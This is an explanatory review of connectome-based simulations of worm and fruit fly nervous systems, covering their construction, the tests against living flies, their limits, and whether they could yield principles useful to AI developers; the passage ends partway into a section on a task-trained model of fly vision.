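# Connectome-based models of the fly and worm nervous systems, and whether they have given AI usable principles

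## What fly and worm models are, and what spillover would mean

Connectome-based models are computer simulations of a nervous system that take their connections from a map of a real animal's neurons. Most of them copy either the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is transparent and about a millimetre long, or the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Neuroscientists build these simulations to find out how a nervous system turns what an animal senses into what it does. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence follow the work because AI developers might learn something useful from research that aims to copy whole brains in software, long before anyone has copied one.

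A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends signals on, mostly at junctions called synapses. At a chemical synapse, the sending neuron releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely to fire (inhibition). At an electrical synapse, or gap junction, current flows directly from one cell into the next.

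A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) reserve the word for maps of an entire nervous system or at least an entire brain. They concede that their own map of a fly's brain could fail a stricter definition because it lacks the ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord. In a computer, the map is a large table with one row and one column for each neuron. Each entry gives the strength of the connection from one neuron to another, usually as a count of synapses. Most entries are zero because most pairs of neurons have no synapses between them.

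Making a connectome destroys the brain. Researchers fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software then aligns the images into a three-dimensional block, traces each neuron from one section to the next and marks the probable synapses. The software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two into one, so people have to check and correct its work. This proofreading takes more labour than any other step. Maximilian Schons, a physician who led a 2025 survey of the field, estimates that it takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron (*Building Brains on a Computer*, 2026). Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate that proofreading their fly brain took 33 person-years, roughly what Schons's rate implies for that many cells.

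Sydney Brenner's group in Cambridge began slicing worms in the 1970s and in 1986 published a nearly complete diagram of the worm's 302 neurons and some 7,000 connections, according to Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*. The adult fly brain followed in the 2020s, when FlyWire, the consortium behind the map by Dorkenwald and colleagues, reconstructed 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses from one female. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) records that by autumn 2025 researchers had also finished the brain and nerve cord of a male fly and had about ten worm datasets. The cost per neuron had fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. No comparable map existed for any mammal. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with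 about 120,000 neurons, which is fewer than a fly has and a small fraction of the mouse's 70 million or so.

Even the fly map is missing some of the connections it was meant to record. The software detected around 130 million synapses, but only 44.7% of the receiving ends are attached to a proofread neuron. The rest are on fine branches that nobody has joined to a parent cell. Dorkenwald and colleagues are confident that they have nearly all the large connections. In their own analyses they ignore any connection with fewer than five synapses, which leaves about 2.7 million. They also compared their map with an earlier partial map of another fly and found that the strong connections largely agreed. The main cells of the mushroom body, which flies need to learn and remember smells, varied a good deal more.

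### What the map leaves out

An electron micrograph shows that two neurons meet at a synapse, but how one affects the other is much harder to see. That missing information matters for simulating a nervous system from its connectome.

The first gap is the sign of each connection, meaning whether it excites or inhibits. FlyWire fills this gap by statistically predicting which of six neurotransmitters each neuron releases. Dorkenwald and colleagues then assume that each neuron releases only one, that acetylcholine excites, and that GABA and glutamate inhibit. They describe the predictions as highly accurate in aggregate but possibly wrong for any given synapse, and note that some fly neurons release more than one transmitter.

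Connection strength is also missing from the connectome. Modellers usually estimate it from the number of synapses, which is reasonable because more synapses have more effect, other things being equal. But in some fly neurons an inhibitory synapse can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one, so the estimate can be off by a factor of ten.

The fly map omits electrical synapses because the images are too coarse to show them. The worm connectome includes them. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist at Brandeis University, told The Transmitter (*Connectomics 2.0*, 2025) that a map of only chemical synapses will miss many parallel pathways, since two cells may be connected by both kinds of synapse.

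Neuromodulators are substances that spread through the fluid around neurons and change how those neurons behave for seconds, minutes or longer. The classic example is the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters, where about 30 neurons drive two rhythms, one in the stomach's grinding teeth and one in its outlet. Marder and others showed that certain neuromodulators make a neuron from one rhythm change its tempo and join the other, even though the wiring stays the same. Anyone predicting the animal's behaviour from the wiring diagram would therefore also need to know which neuromodulators were present at the time.

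The last omission is plasticity, the changes in the strength or existence of synapses by which nervous systems learn. A connectome records one animal at the moment of its death, so it doesn't show these changes. Adriane Otopalik, a group leader at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that change with experience is "what makes a brain a brain" and that a model without it struck her as odd.

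A modeller has to supply all of this, along with the electrical properties of the neurons. Each number that nobody has measured is a free parameter, which the modeller must choose or fit. Much of the argument about fly and worm models is about how many free parameters they have and where the values come from.

### An old dispute about wiring

Neuroscientists were debating the value of a wiring diagram alone well before the fly map existed. In 2012, Sebastian Seung, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, debated Anthony Movshon of New York University at Columbia University. Seung argued that tracing every connection was the best way to understand perception, memory and disorders such as schizophrenia, which he suspected were faults in wiring. Movshon did not object to collecting the data, but *Brain Brawl*, Hutton's recap of the debate, reports two of his objections to Seung's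 position. First, a connectome describes the cells of one individual, while answering the big questions requires finding patterns that hold across many brains. Second, even a perfect map would not explain how the brain computes, particularly if memory depends on molecular switches inside the synapse that the map does not show.

Movshon's best evidence was the worm. Biologists had had its connectome for 25 years but still had no comprehensive model of how its nervous system produced its behaviour. "That connectome by itself has not explained anything," he said. Cornelia Bargmann, who was in the audience and had studied the worm for more than two decades, disagreed, at least about its rapid behaviours. She said researchers had learned much of what they knew about those behaviours with the help of the wiring diagram. Her side could cite Martin Chalfie's work on touch in the 1980s. A worm backs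 away when something pokes its head and moves forward when something touches its tail. Chalfie used the diagram to pick out the neurons likely to carry each response, destroyed them with a laser, and found that he had picked correctly.

But in 2013 Bargmann and Marder published a commentary in *Nature Methods* asking what besides connectivity is needed to understand a circuit. They used the same touch reflex to show that synapse counts can mislead about which connections matter. The touch-sensing neurons in the tail form 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron, but only one class, which accounts for four of those synapses, is essential to the response. For touch to the head, the connection that matters consists of only two of 58 synapses, both gap junctions.

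That example matters for the fly models, most of which treat synapse counts as connection strengths and all of which lack data on gap junctions. The models could still succeed, because counts may be a better guide to strength in a fly than in a worm, and a simulation can get a circuit roughly right without getting each link right. Both sides in 2012 accepted that a map was useful but disagreed about how far it could take anyone without years of further measurement. Recent fly simulations, which made correct predictions about taste and motion vision, are the best evidence so far for Seung's side. But when Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin of Stanford University compared such predictions with recordings from the fly's visual system, they found that pairs of cell types with some shared connectivity did not necessarily respond alike. Clandinin thinks connectome-based simulations give a rough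 picture of what a region does but become unreliable at the level of the single cell type.

### From a connectome to an emulation

News reports tend to conflate several things that the technical literature distinguishes, including connectomes and the models built from them. A connectome is a dataset of the connections between neurons. A connectome-constrained model is a simulation that takes its connections from a measured connectome and has its other properties assumed or fitted. One example is the fly brain simulation that a Berkeley group published in 2024.

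Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" in a stronger sense than "simulation", following a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation only has to match the original's outputs, while an emulation must match them by reproducing the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

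A whole brain emulation, then, reproduces what a particular brain does because it copies how the parts work. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, and they set a separate and much higher bar for "minimal brain emulation":

- a complete and verified connectome
- diverse cell types, possibly including cells that are not neurons
- neurons modelled in several compartments instead of as single points
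- full plasticity, including the growth and pruning of connections
- interacting systems of neuromodulators
- time steps of microseconds or less
- roughly the whole body, as well as the brain

A model can pass the test on neuron numbers and fail the rest. The Berkeley simulation covers over 127,000 neurons, about 91% of the FlyWire total, but does not learn. Schons used a shorter list of his own and found no existing model of any animal that had everything on it. Such lists are judgements, since no official standard exists. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that it is unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs, so their criteria could be too strict or omit something essential.

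A partial emulation is a simulation that copies some parts or properties of a nervous system and leaves out others. The term covers connectome-constrained models of a whole brain or just the visual system. It also covers models that copy the behaviour of real neurons but rely on guesses about the wiring, as existing models of mouse cortex largely do.

### The spillover worry

In this debate, spillover means that AI developers use knowledge or tools from research aimed at brain emulation. The worry is that partial results could speed up AI years before any emulation runs. An emulation needs all its parts to work together, whereas an AI developer may need only one of them and can use it as soon as it is ready.

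Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman raised the possibility of spillover early, in joint work that Salamon presented at the AGI-11 conference in 2011. Both worked at the Singularity Institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which released the talk in 2014 (MIRI). The talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, was largely sympathetic to emulation. Salamon reasoned that copies of human beings would at least be a relatively known quantity, with something like human values, and might therefore be a safer base for developing more powerful AI. She then asked whether anyone could arrange for emulation to arrive first. Emulation had three main inputs, computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and more research money could probably speed up computational neuroscience. "But all three of these inputs also speed up brain-like AI," she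 said, and she left open whether emulation or brain-like AI would gain more.

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, discussed this problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours summarises his reasoning in *Whole brain emulation*: scanning and simulating brains will produce data that may give insight into how brains work, which could help people build neuromorphic AI, a kind of AI that draws on the brain without fully copying it. Bostrom thought neuromorphic AI less safe than other kinds. His full argument has several more steps and has drawn criticism, but evidence from small animals can test only the step from partial results to usable ideas.

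No mammal has a connectome, so a test of whether connectomes help AI has to begin with animals that do. 80,000 Hours also expects researchers to emulate simple organisms such as *C. elegans* well before humans, which should give some warning of what is coming. A lack of results from the fly would mean much less than a lack of results from the worm, because the worm's wiring has been available for 40 years, while the complete wiring of the fly brain was published only about two years ago. Even a lack of results from the worm would be ambiguous. It could mean that methods are hard to extract from wiring diagrams, or only that 302 neurons contain little that an engineer would want.

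Research on these animals can yield biological findings, which are facts about the animal. For example, a simulation of taste in the fly identified neurons that help extend the proboscis towards sugar, and silencing those neurons in living flies blocked the movement. This taught biologists something about flies, but an AI developer could not use the finding directly.

A computational principle is a method of processing information that people can state and use without reference to the animal it came from. The spillover worry is mostly about such principles, which some enthusiasts hope to find. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), Schons compares looking for them to looking for useful molecules in plants and animals. Schons's reasoning is that evolution has been producing solutions to computational problems for a very long time, and people could find these solutions in brains, perhaps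 including ways to compute with far less energy. To matter for AI, such a principle would have to be new to engineers or work better than what they already use.

The remaining kind of product is a tool, a dataset or a chip. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, emulating a mammal's brain would strain computer memory and the links between processors more than computing speed. Hardware that eased those limits could be useful in AI even if nobody had learned anything about how brains think. So far, the best-documented transfer of tools has been from AI to connectomics. Seung's group began applying convolutional networks, a standard AI method for analysing images, to electron micrographs in 2007, and the Seung Lab's *Welcome to the Connectomic Era* credits the continued development of that approach with producing the fly connectome.

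Ideas from AI have also helped biologists interpret the fly. Seung's laboratory reports that many types of inhibitory neuron in the fly's visual system normalise signals, keeping them within a workable range, and says the discovery drew on the analogy between fly vision and convolutional networks.

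## Turning the fly's wiring diagram into a running brain model

Most later work on the whole fly brain builds on a simulation from Berkeley. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned FlyWire's map into a network of 127,400 simulated neurons. They used it to predict which neurons fire when a fly tastes sugar or feels something move its antennae, and tested many of the predictions in living flies. They did not train the network on any task. Nearly everything in it comes from the connectome or earlier work on fly neurons, and they fitted only one number themselves.

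### From synapse counts to a simulation

Shiu and colleagues calculated the weight of each connection between two neurons by multiplying its synapse count in FlyWire by a constant, W_syn, of 0.275 millivolts. The weight is positive if the sending neuron excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them. For example, a connection with 20 excitatory synapses has a weight of 5.5 millivolts.

The sign of each connection comes from FlyWire's neurotransmitter predictions. These can differ between the synapses of one neuron, so the group treated a neuron as inhibiting all its targets if more than half of its output sites were predicted to release GABA or glutamate, and as exciting them all otherwise. Neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, about 7% of the total, count as excitatory, although these substances often act as slow neuromodulators.

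Each simulated cell is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple model neuron that sums its inputs, loses charge over time and fires when it reaches a threshold. All 127,400 have the same electrical properties, whatever their size, shape or type. Two numbers describe the state of a neuron at any moment: v, the voltage across its membrane, and g, the input arriving through its synapses. They follow two equations:

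dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

The equation for v moves the voltage towards a level g millivolts above rest, so the voltage returns to rest once the input has gone. The equation for g makes the input decay. A neuron that reaches the threshold fires, drops back to its resting voltage and does not respond to input for a moment. After a short delay, g in each of its targets jumps by the weight of the connection.

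| Constant | Value |
|---|---|
| Resting voltage (v_rest), also the voltage after a spike | −52 mV |
| Firing threshold | −45 mV |
| Membrane time constant (T) | 20 ms |
| Decay time of synaptic input (τ) | 5 ms |
| Delay between a spike and its effect | 1.8 ms |
| Refractory period, when the neuron ignores input | 2.2 ms |
| Weight per synapse (W_syn) | 0.275 mV |

Shiu and colleagues took all of these except W_syn from earlier models and recordings. They set W_syn so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to roughly 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the fly's feeding tube (proboscis).

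The paper describes W_syn as the model's only free parameter, whereas another group's task-trained model of fly vision has 734. But the model also gives all 127,400 neurons the same borrowed constants, which nobody has measured in most of them. That is a large assumption, even though it doesn't add to the number of free parameters.

In each experiment, the group made selected sensory neurons fire at random times with a set average rate and recorded which other neurons fired. The rest of the network started silent because every neuron had a baseline firing rate of zero. They ran each experiment 30 times, simulating one second of activity per run. Simulating one second of sugar tasting takes about five minutes on a single processor thread.

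### How much input makes a neuron fire

The constants determine how strong a pathway has to be before it carries a signal. Suppose that n excitatory synapses act on a resting neuron at the same instant. Its g jumps to 0.275 × n millivolts, which can be called g₀, and begins to decay. The voltage climbs after it, but the membrane leaks all the while. Solving the two equations gives the rise above rest after t milliseconds:

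v − v_rest = g₀ × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5)) / 3

The rise peaks after about 9.2 milliseconds at 15.7% of g₀. A single synapse therefore lifts the voltage by at most 0.043 millivolts. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so the neuron fires only if about 162 excitatory synapses act at once.

Very few connections in the fly brain are that strong. Even if all of FlyWire's 54.5 million synapses belonged to the 2.7 million connections with at least five synapses, each connection would average only about 20. So one spike from one neuron almost never makes another neuron fire. That usually takes many neurons firing together or a few firing repeatedly. If the inputs fire 100 times a second, the average input alone reaches the threshold with about 51 synapses. At 200 times a second, about 25 are enough.

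*Connectomic analysis of taste circuits in Drosophila* (2025) reports runs of the model in which taste receptors fired at 25 to 200 hertz (spikes per second). The second-order neurons, which are directly downstream of the receptors, typically had a median of more than 40 synapses from the receptors if they fired and fewer than 10 if they stayed silent. When the receptors fired at the higher rates, most second-order neurons fired too. Only a minority of third-order neurons, one step further on, did so, because many are inhibited or also need input from elsewhere. In most conditions, less than 1% of the brain was active.

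### Testing the model on taste

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis. Shiu and colleagues chose this reflex because the FlyWire map includes both the taste receptors and the motor neurons involved, and because earlier experiments had already identified many of the cells in between. When they activated the sugar neurons on the left side of the head in the model at 10 hertz, 45 neurons responded. At 200 hertz, 455 responded, including the motor neuron MN9. The right MN9 fired more strongly than the left, which fits the behaviour of real flies: they curve the proboscis towards food that they taste on only one side.

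To test whether the result depended on the fly's particular wiring, the group shuffled the connection weights at random while preserving their overall distribution. Driving the sugar neurons at 100 hertz made MN9 fire in 100% of runs with the real weights, but in 1 of 100 with shuffled weights.

This shows that not every network of the same size and general statistics would pass a taste signal to MN9. It is weaker evidence about how exact the weights must be, since a complete shuffle scatters the strong connections and would break almost any pathway. The comparison is also biased, because the group chose W_syn to make MN9 respond in the real network and then used the same value in the shuffled networks. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, proves that this kind of selection favours the real wiring even when neither wiring is better on average. Liu's remedy is to tune each wiring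 separately, within limits set by independent measurements. In tests of this method on smaller fly circuits, some claimed advantages of real wiring remained and others reversed.

Liu did not rerun the sugar experiment. A fairer version would refit W_syn for every shuffled network and check that MN9 does not fire when the input is unrelated to food, since a large enough W_syn could make almost everything fire. The gap between 100% and 1% is so wide that the real wiring would probably still do better, but by an unknown margin.

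Most of the taste experiments tested the roles of individual neurons. In the simulation, the group stimulated each of the 200 most active neurons alone to see whether it could fire MN9, and silenced each one while the sugar neurons were firing. Stimulating any one of 47 sugar-responsive neurons was enough to fire MN9, and silencing any one of 14 of those 47 cut MN9's firing rate by at least a fifth. Earlier experiments in flies had found ten cell types that respond to sugar and trigger proboscis extension. All ten respond to sugar in the model, and eight can fire MN9. Flies need five of the ten for a normal response to sugar, and the model correctly identified three of those five.

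The group used water to test the model's predictions about unfamiliar parts of the circuit. In the model, sugar and water activate largely the same neurons. When each makes MN9 fire at 40 hertz, 377 neurons respond to sugar and 391 to water, with 250 responding to both. The group silenced six cell types that the model predicted were necessary for the response to water, and silencing five of them made thirsty flies extend the proboscis less. Of five water-responsive types predicted to be unnecessary, four proved unnecessary. Silencing the sugar receptors also weakened the response to water, which biologists had linked only to the water receptors.

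The most surprising prediction by Shiu and colleagues' model was that MN9 would fire less when taste neurons carrying a receptor called Ir94e were activated together with the sugar neurons. Earlier work had suggested that the Ir94e cells help attract flies to low concentrations of salt, and nobody had described their effect on the proboscis. In the model, strong Ir94e input could not silence MN9 when sugar input was also strong, whereas strong bitter input could.

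The researchers tested this with optogenetics, using light to activate genetically engineered neurons. Activating the Ir94e neurons made flies less likely to extend the proboscis to a weak (50 millimolar) sugar solution. When the solution was twenty times stronger (1 molar), activating bitter neurons still suppressed the response, but activating Ir94e neurons did not. The model had therefore correctly predicted both the direction of an unknown effect and its rough strength. However, this success depends on the model's assumption that glutamate is inhibitory, when it actually excites some fly neurons and inhibits others. When the researchers made glutamate excitatory throughout the model, the inhibition by bitter and Ir94e neurons disappeared.

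### Testing the model on grooming

W_syn had been set using the sugar reflex, so the antennal grooming circuit, which shares no neurons with the feeding circuit, is a cleaner test of the model. Flies clean their antennae when sensory neurons in the Johnston's organ, a structure in the antenna, detect movement. Earlier work had traced the signal through two types of interneuron, aBN1 and aBN2, to two types of descending neuron, aDN1 and aDN2, which carry commands towards the legs.

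Shiu and colleagues activated 147 of the sensory neurons in the model and looked for cells that influenced aDN1. All four known cell types in the circuit responded. Besides aDN1 itself, only four neurons could make aDN1 fire. These were aBN1, aDN2 and two others that drove it at less than 2 hertz. Silencing aBN1, aDN2 or a descending neuron related to aBN2 reduced aDN1's response by more than 20%, and no other neuron had that large an effect. The simulation started from the two ends of the pathway and recovered a circuit that biologists had needed years of experiments to find.

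The model also predicted that activating one population of the sensory neurons, JO-CE, would excite aBN1, but activating another, JO-F, would not. The researchers found the same difference when they activated each population in flies and recorded aBN1's activity. From the direct connections alone, one would expect both to excite aBN1, since JO-CE makes 103 synapses onto it and JO-F makes 78. The likely reason for the difference is that three inhibitory neurons receive input from JO-F and connect to aBN1, cancelling the direct excitation. Silencing those three in the model lets JO-F activate aBN1, but the researchers had not yet tried this in flies.

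Synapse counts do not explain why a fly covered in dust cleans its eyes before its proboscis. In *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture*, Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues (2026) mapped the neurons that sense the movement of bristles on the head. The 405 neurons that serve the eye bristles have 9% of the synapses, while 35 neurons that serve the taste bristles on the proboscis have 45%. If the strongest input determined what the fly cleaned first, the proboscis would come before the eyes. Calle-Schuler and colleagues suspect that inhibition of the sensory neurons sets the order.

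### What the accuracy figures measure

Shiu and colleagues compared 164 results from the model with experiments and found agreement in 91% of cases. Agreement falls to 84% without one large activation screen, which contributed 106 of the comparisons. These percentages correspond to about 101 matches among the screen comparisons and about 49 among the other 58.

The group screened 106 cell types in the feeding region of the brain that they could both find in FlyWire and activate with light in flies. They tested ten flies for each type, and the scorers did not know which type each fly was testing. A type counted as positive if any fly lifted its rostrum. In the model, they drove each type at 50 hertz and counted any firing of MN9 as a positive prediction.

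| | Flies lifted the rostrum | Flies did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MN9 fired in the model | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| MN9 stayed silent in the model | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 14 | 92 | 106 |

The model was right for 101 of 106 cell types, or about 95%. But 92 of those cell types have no effect on the rostrum, so predicting no effect every time would have been right in 87% of cases. Human Progress's popular account of Eon Systems' simulated fly body says the underlying brain model predicts motor behaviour with "95% accuracy", which appears to be the figure from this screen.

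The model identified cell types that move the rostrum much better than chance. Of the 11 types it picked, 10 were correct, whereas a random pick of 11 would include one or two correct types on average. Those 10 were 71% of the 14 types that move the rostrum. This is a very good list for a biologist deciding which cells to test next, but it gives only yes-or-no answers. Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate and advise comparing broad differences between conditions.

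The results also depend on how strongly the cells are stimulated, with five more false positives in the screen at 200 hertz than at 50. Assuming that glutamate is excitatory raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 16%. But changing W_syn by 30% in either direction left overall accuracy at 85% or 88%, and making inhibition 50% weaker or stronger left it at 88% or 89%. The W_syn test was fairly lenient, though, because the group adjusted the sensory input to compensate for the change.

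Some of the 164 comparisons were also with results the researchers already had from earlier work on feeding and grooming, so they were not forecasts. The water, Ir94e and JO-F experiments are more persuasive than the overall percentage because the group made specific predictions and then tested them in flies.

### Why some predictions fail

One failure involves a cell type called Phantom, which triggers proboscis extension in flies but has no effect on MN9 in the model. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory cell type, Scapula, which in turn inhibits Roundup, a cell type that drives MN9. In a living fly, Phantom may release Roundup by inhibiting Scapula. In the model, Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect. The model will fail in this way for any circuit that works by lifting constant inhibition, as long as every neuron has a baseline firing rate of zero.

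The other case is Usnea, a cell type that flies need for a normal response to sugar and that can trigger proboscis extension by itself. The model predicted neither role. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea releases neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act beyond the synapse and that the wiring diagram doesn't record. When they blocked a gene needed to process neuropeptides in Usnea alone, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

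A test on another fly's wiring diagram supports the explanation from baseline activity. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) applied the same equations and constants to a map of a different female fly's brain and nerve cord. In walking flies, the descending neuron DNa02 steers by shortening the steps of the legs on its own side. When the model network had no baseline activity, DNa02 could only add activity to those legs. When Minnick and colleagues gave every neuron a weak random input of 2 hertz, DNa02 lowered the activity on its own side, as it does in the animal, although the effect fell just short of the threshold they had set beforehand.

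The researchers also found a failure caused by missing gap junctions, which are electrical synapses. The giant fibre, a large neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump, excites a leg motor neuron partly through these junctions. The map has only 13 chemical synapses between the two cell types across both sides of the body, and the signal does not get through in the model. It does once they add an artificial connection worth 104 synapses on each side.

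### What later studies did with the model

The sugar result only partly replicated in a model of a second fly. Minnick and colleagues found that sugar input made MN9 fire at just 1.9 hertz, and only when they drove the receptors at 200 hertz. Bitter and Ir94e input still suppressed the response, but water no longer made MN9 fire. The new map may partly explain these differences. It has about 207 synapses per neuron, compared with about 391 in FlyWire, and its makers warn that their software misses some kinds of connection. Shiu and colleagues had already found that water loses much of its effect on MN9 when W_syn is 30% lower, so the value of 0.275 millivolts seems to reflect FlyWire's synapse counts as much as the fly's biology.

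Minnick and colleagues tested 15 known pathways against criteria they had written down in advance. Seven met the criteria, and all seven failed them in a control network that kept the number and sign of every neuron's connections but shuffled its partners. A pathway generally carried a signal if it supplied at least 2% of the target's input synapses. This rule is useful for reading a connectome, but Minnick and colleagues say it depends on the model's particular weight and threshold.

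In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, the independent researcher Asis (2026) reran 13 of the original results on a newer release of FlyWire. Eight were reproduced fully, three partly and two not at all. The rerun was not an exact replication, because it dropped all connections of fewer than five synapses and reversed the sign of 44 neurons. With settings close to those of the released model, four of five results held.

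Both groups had trouble modelling smell. In a living fly, an odour activates about 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, the main cells of the mushroom body, and different odours activate different sets. Minnick and colleagues found that any odour activated 68% of them in the unaltered network. Asis found that the signals for different odours had merged one stage earlier. Both blamed a class of excitatory neurons that, in the fly, act largely through electrical synapses, and both had to adjust the network by hand to separate the odours.

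After these repairs, Asis added learning. Simulated punishment weakened the synapses from active Kenyon cells to the neurons that promote approach. Thirty pairings of an odour with punishment cut those neurons' response to that odour from 11.3 to 0.3 hertz, while their response to an unpunished odour changed little. Asis built in a learning rule derived from measurements in living flies, so the simulation shows that the rule can work with this wiring but does not reveal a new one.

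In a companion paper, *Neural circuit mechanisms underlying context-specific halting in Drosophila* (2024), Sapkal and colleagues used the model alongside experiments to look for neurons that stop a fly from walking. Because sugar makes flies stop, they simulated neurons that drive walking together with neurons that sense sugar. They found two mechanisms. During feeding, inhibitory neurons switch off the brain's commands to walk. During grooming, excitatory neurons in the nerve cord act as a brake and stiffen the legs.

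Christie, Dadyala and colleagues (2025), in *From perception to valence*, studied a pair of neurons called fox, found by screening flies for cells whose activation is rewarding. In the simulation, sugar input reached the dopamine neurons that reinforce learning, and silencing fox almost completely blocked it. Experiments in real flies were consistent with the simulation, as stimulating fox activated those dopamine neurons and blocking fox impaired learning from artificially activated sweet taste.

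The simulation is less reliable than the experiments. Asis tried to repeat it and got at most 17 of the 307 dopamine neurons to respond, compared with the roughly 200 that Christie and colleagues reported, and silencing fox made no difference. Christie and colleagues had raised W_syn to as much as 0.39 millivolts, well outside the 30% range that Shiu and colleagues had checked. Asis could not match every setting, so differences between the two implementations may explain the discrepancy. Even so, the imaging and behaviour are better evidence for the role of fox, and the simulation is best treated as a source of the hypothesis.

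*Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026) extends the model to vision. It feeds simulated images into one eye and follows the activity to neurons tuned to the orientation of edges. Vision is harder for the model than taste, because many neurons early in the fly's visual system signal with graded voltages instead of spikes. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) uses the sugar experiment to test Loihi 2 chips. The experiment is convenient for this because its activity stays within a few hundred neurons.

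Other similar models have had comparable success. In *The Drosophila connectome reveals axo-axonic synapses on descending neurons* (2026), Ceballos, Lopez and colleagues simulated the nerve cord and picked out eight neurons likely to affect the escape circuit. Activating them in flies made the giant fibre more excitable. A grooming model by Gizem Özdil and colleagues pointed to ten types of neuron that coordinate cleaning movements. The Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* reports that activating an inhibitory type stopped flies grooming almost at once.

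### Whether any of it applies beyond flies

Almost all the findings from the model are biological, including the effect of the Ir94e neurons and the pathway that sugar and water share.

Fox comes closest to a computational principle, because one can describe its wiring without mentioning flies. Many taste inputs converge on this one pair of neurons, which then passes a signal meaning roughly "good" to the circuits for feeding and learning. Christie and colleagues call this an hourglass and think it may occur in other species, noting that taste signals in mammals also pass through a narrow relay before spreading out. But engineers have long built networks with narrow middle layers, and nobody has shown that the fly's version works better. The inhibition that cancels JO-F's direct excitation is also elegant, but artificial networks with negative weights already do the same thing.

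The model is also more widely useful for choosing experiments. Silencing 200 neurons one at a time takes a few days of computing, while doing it in flies would mean finding or breeding a separate genetic line for nearly every cell type. For people interested in brain emulation, the model shows that wiring and connection signs, even with very crude simulated neurons, are enough to identify many of the cells in short pathways from a sense organ to a movement. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, argues that such models should be trusted for populations of neurons but not for single cells. That may be too strict for taste pathways, where the model was often right about individual cell types, but it fits the model's false odour responses and unreliable firing rates.

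## Training a model of fly vision on a task

The Berkeley simulation gives every neuron in the fly's brain the same borrowed electrical properties. Task optimisation is another way to fill the gaps in a connectome. The modeller keeps the wiring fixed and adjusts the unknown parameters by training the model on a task that biologists think the real circuit performs. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, applied this method to the part of the fly's brain that detects visual motion. They used no recordings of neural activity to build or train the model, so they could test it against recordings that other laboratories had made in living flies.

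### How a fly detects motion

A fly's compound eye has roughly 700 to 900 units called ommatidia, each pointing in a slightly different direction. The optic lobe lies behind the eye, and its neurons form columns that match the ommatidia one to one.

A single light sensor cannot detect direction, because an object passing in front of it causes the same change in brightness whichever way it moves. A circuit has to compare signals from at least two points at different times. It also needs a nonlinear step, such as multiplication or a threshold, as Clark and Fitzgerald (2024) explain in *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation*. If the circuit only added the signals, the average total would be the same for both directions.

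One well-known solution is the correlator, which researchers first proposed to explain how insects respond to moving scenes. If A and B are the brightness at two neighbouring points, with A on the left, and d is a short delay, the correlator computes:

A(t − d) × B(t) − A(t) × B(t − d)

A bright spot moving to the right reaches A before B. The delayed signal from A then coincides with the signal from B, so their product is large and the output is positive. A spot moving to the left makes the output negative.

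Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed a different mechanism for the rabbit's retina, in which one point excites the detector and a neighbouring point inhibits it after a delay. If an object passes the inhibitory point first, the delayed inhibition arrives with the excitation and cancels it. If the object comes from the other side, the excitation arrives before the inhibition, and the detector responds.

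T4 and T5 cells are the first neurons in the fly's visual system to respond most strongly to motion in one direction. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark edges. Both types have four subtypes, labelled a to d, each tuned to a different direction. For T4c, that direction is upward. Biologists also sort the other cells of the optic lobe into ON cells, which become more active when light increases, and OFF cells, which become more active when it decreases.

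### From a partial map to 734 free parameters

Lappalainen and colleagues began building their model before anyone had finished mapping the whole optic lobe, so they merged two partial reconstructions containing 1,801 neurons and added a handmade model of the lamina, the first layer behind the photoreceptors. They worked out the average pattern of connections between each pair of cell types and repeated it across a hexagonal grid of 721 columns. The resulting model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections.

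Most of these simulated neurons are therefore copies of an average rather than individually traced cells. This is a fair approximation in the optic lobe, which has a very regular structure. In the *Peer Review File* that accompanies the paper, the group cites a study of seven columns in which synapse counts varied by roughly 10% between neighbours.
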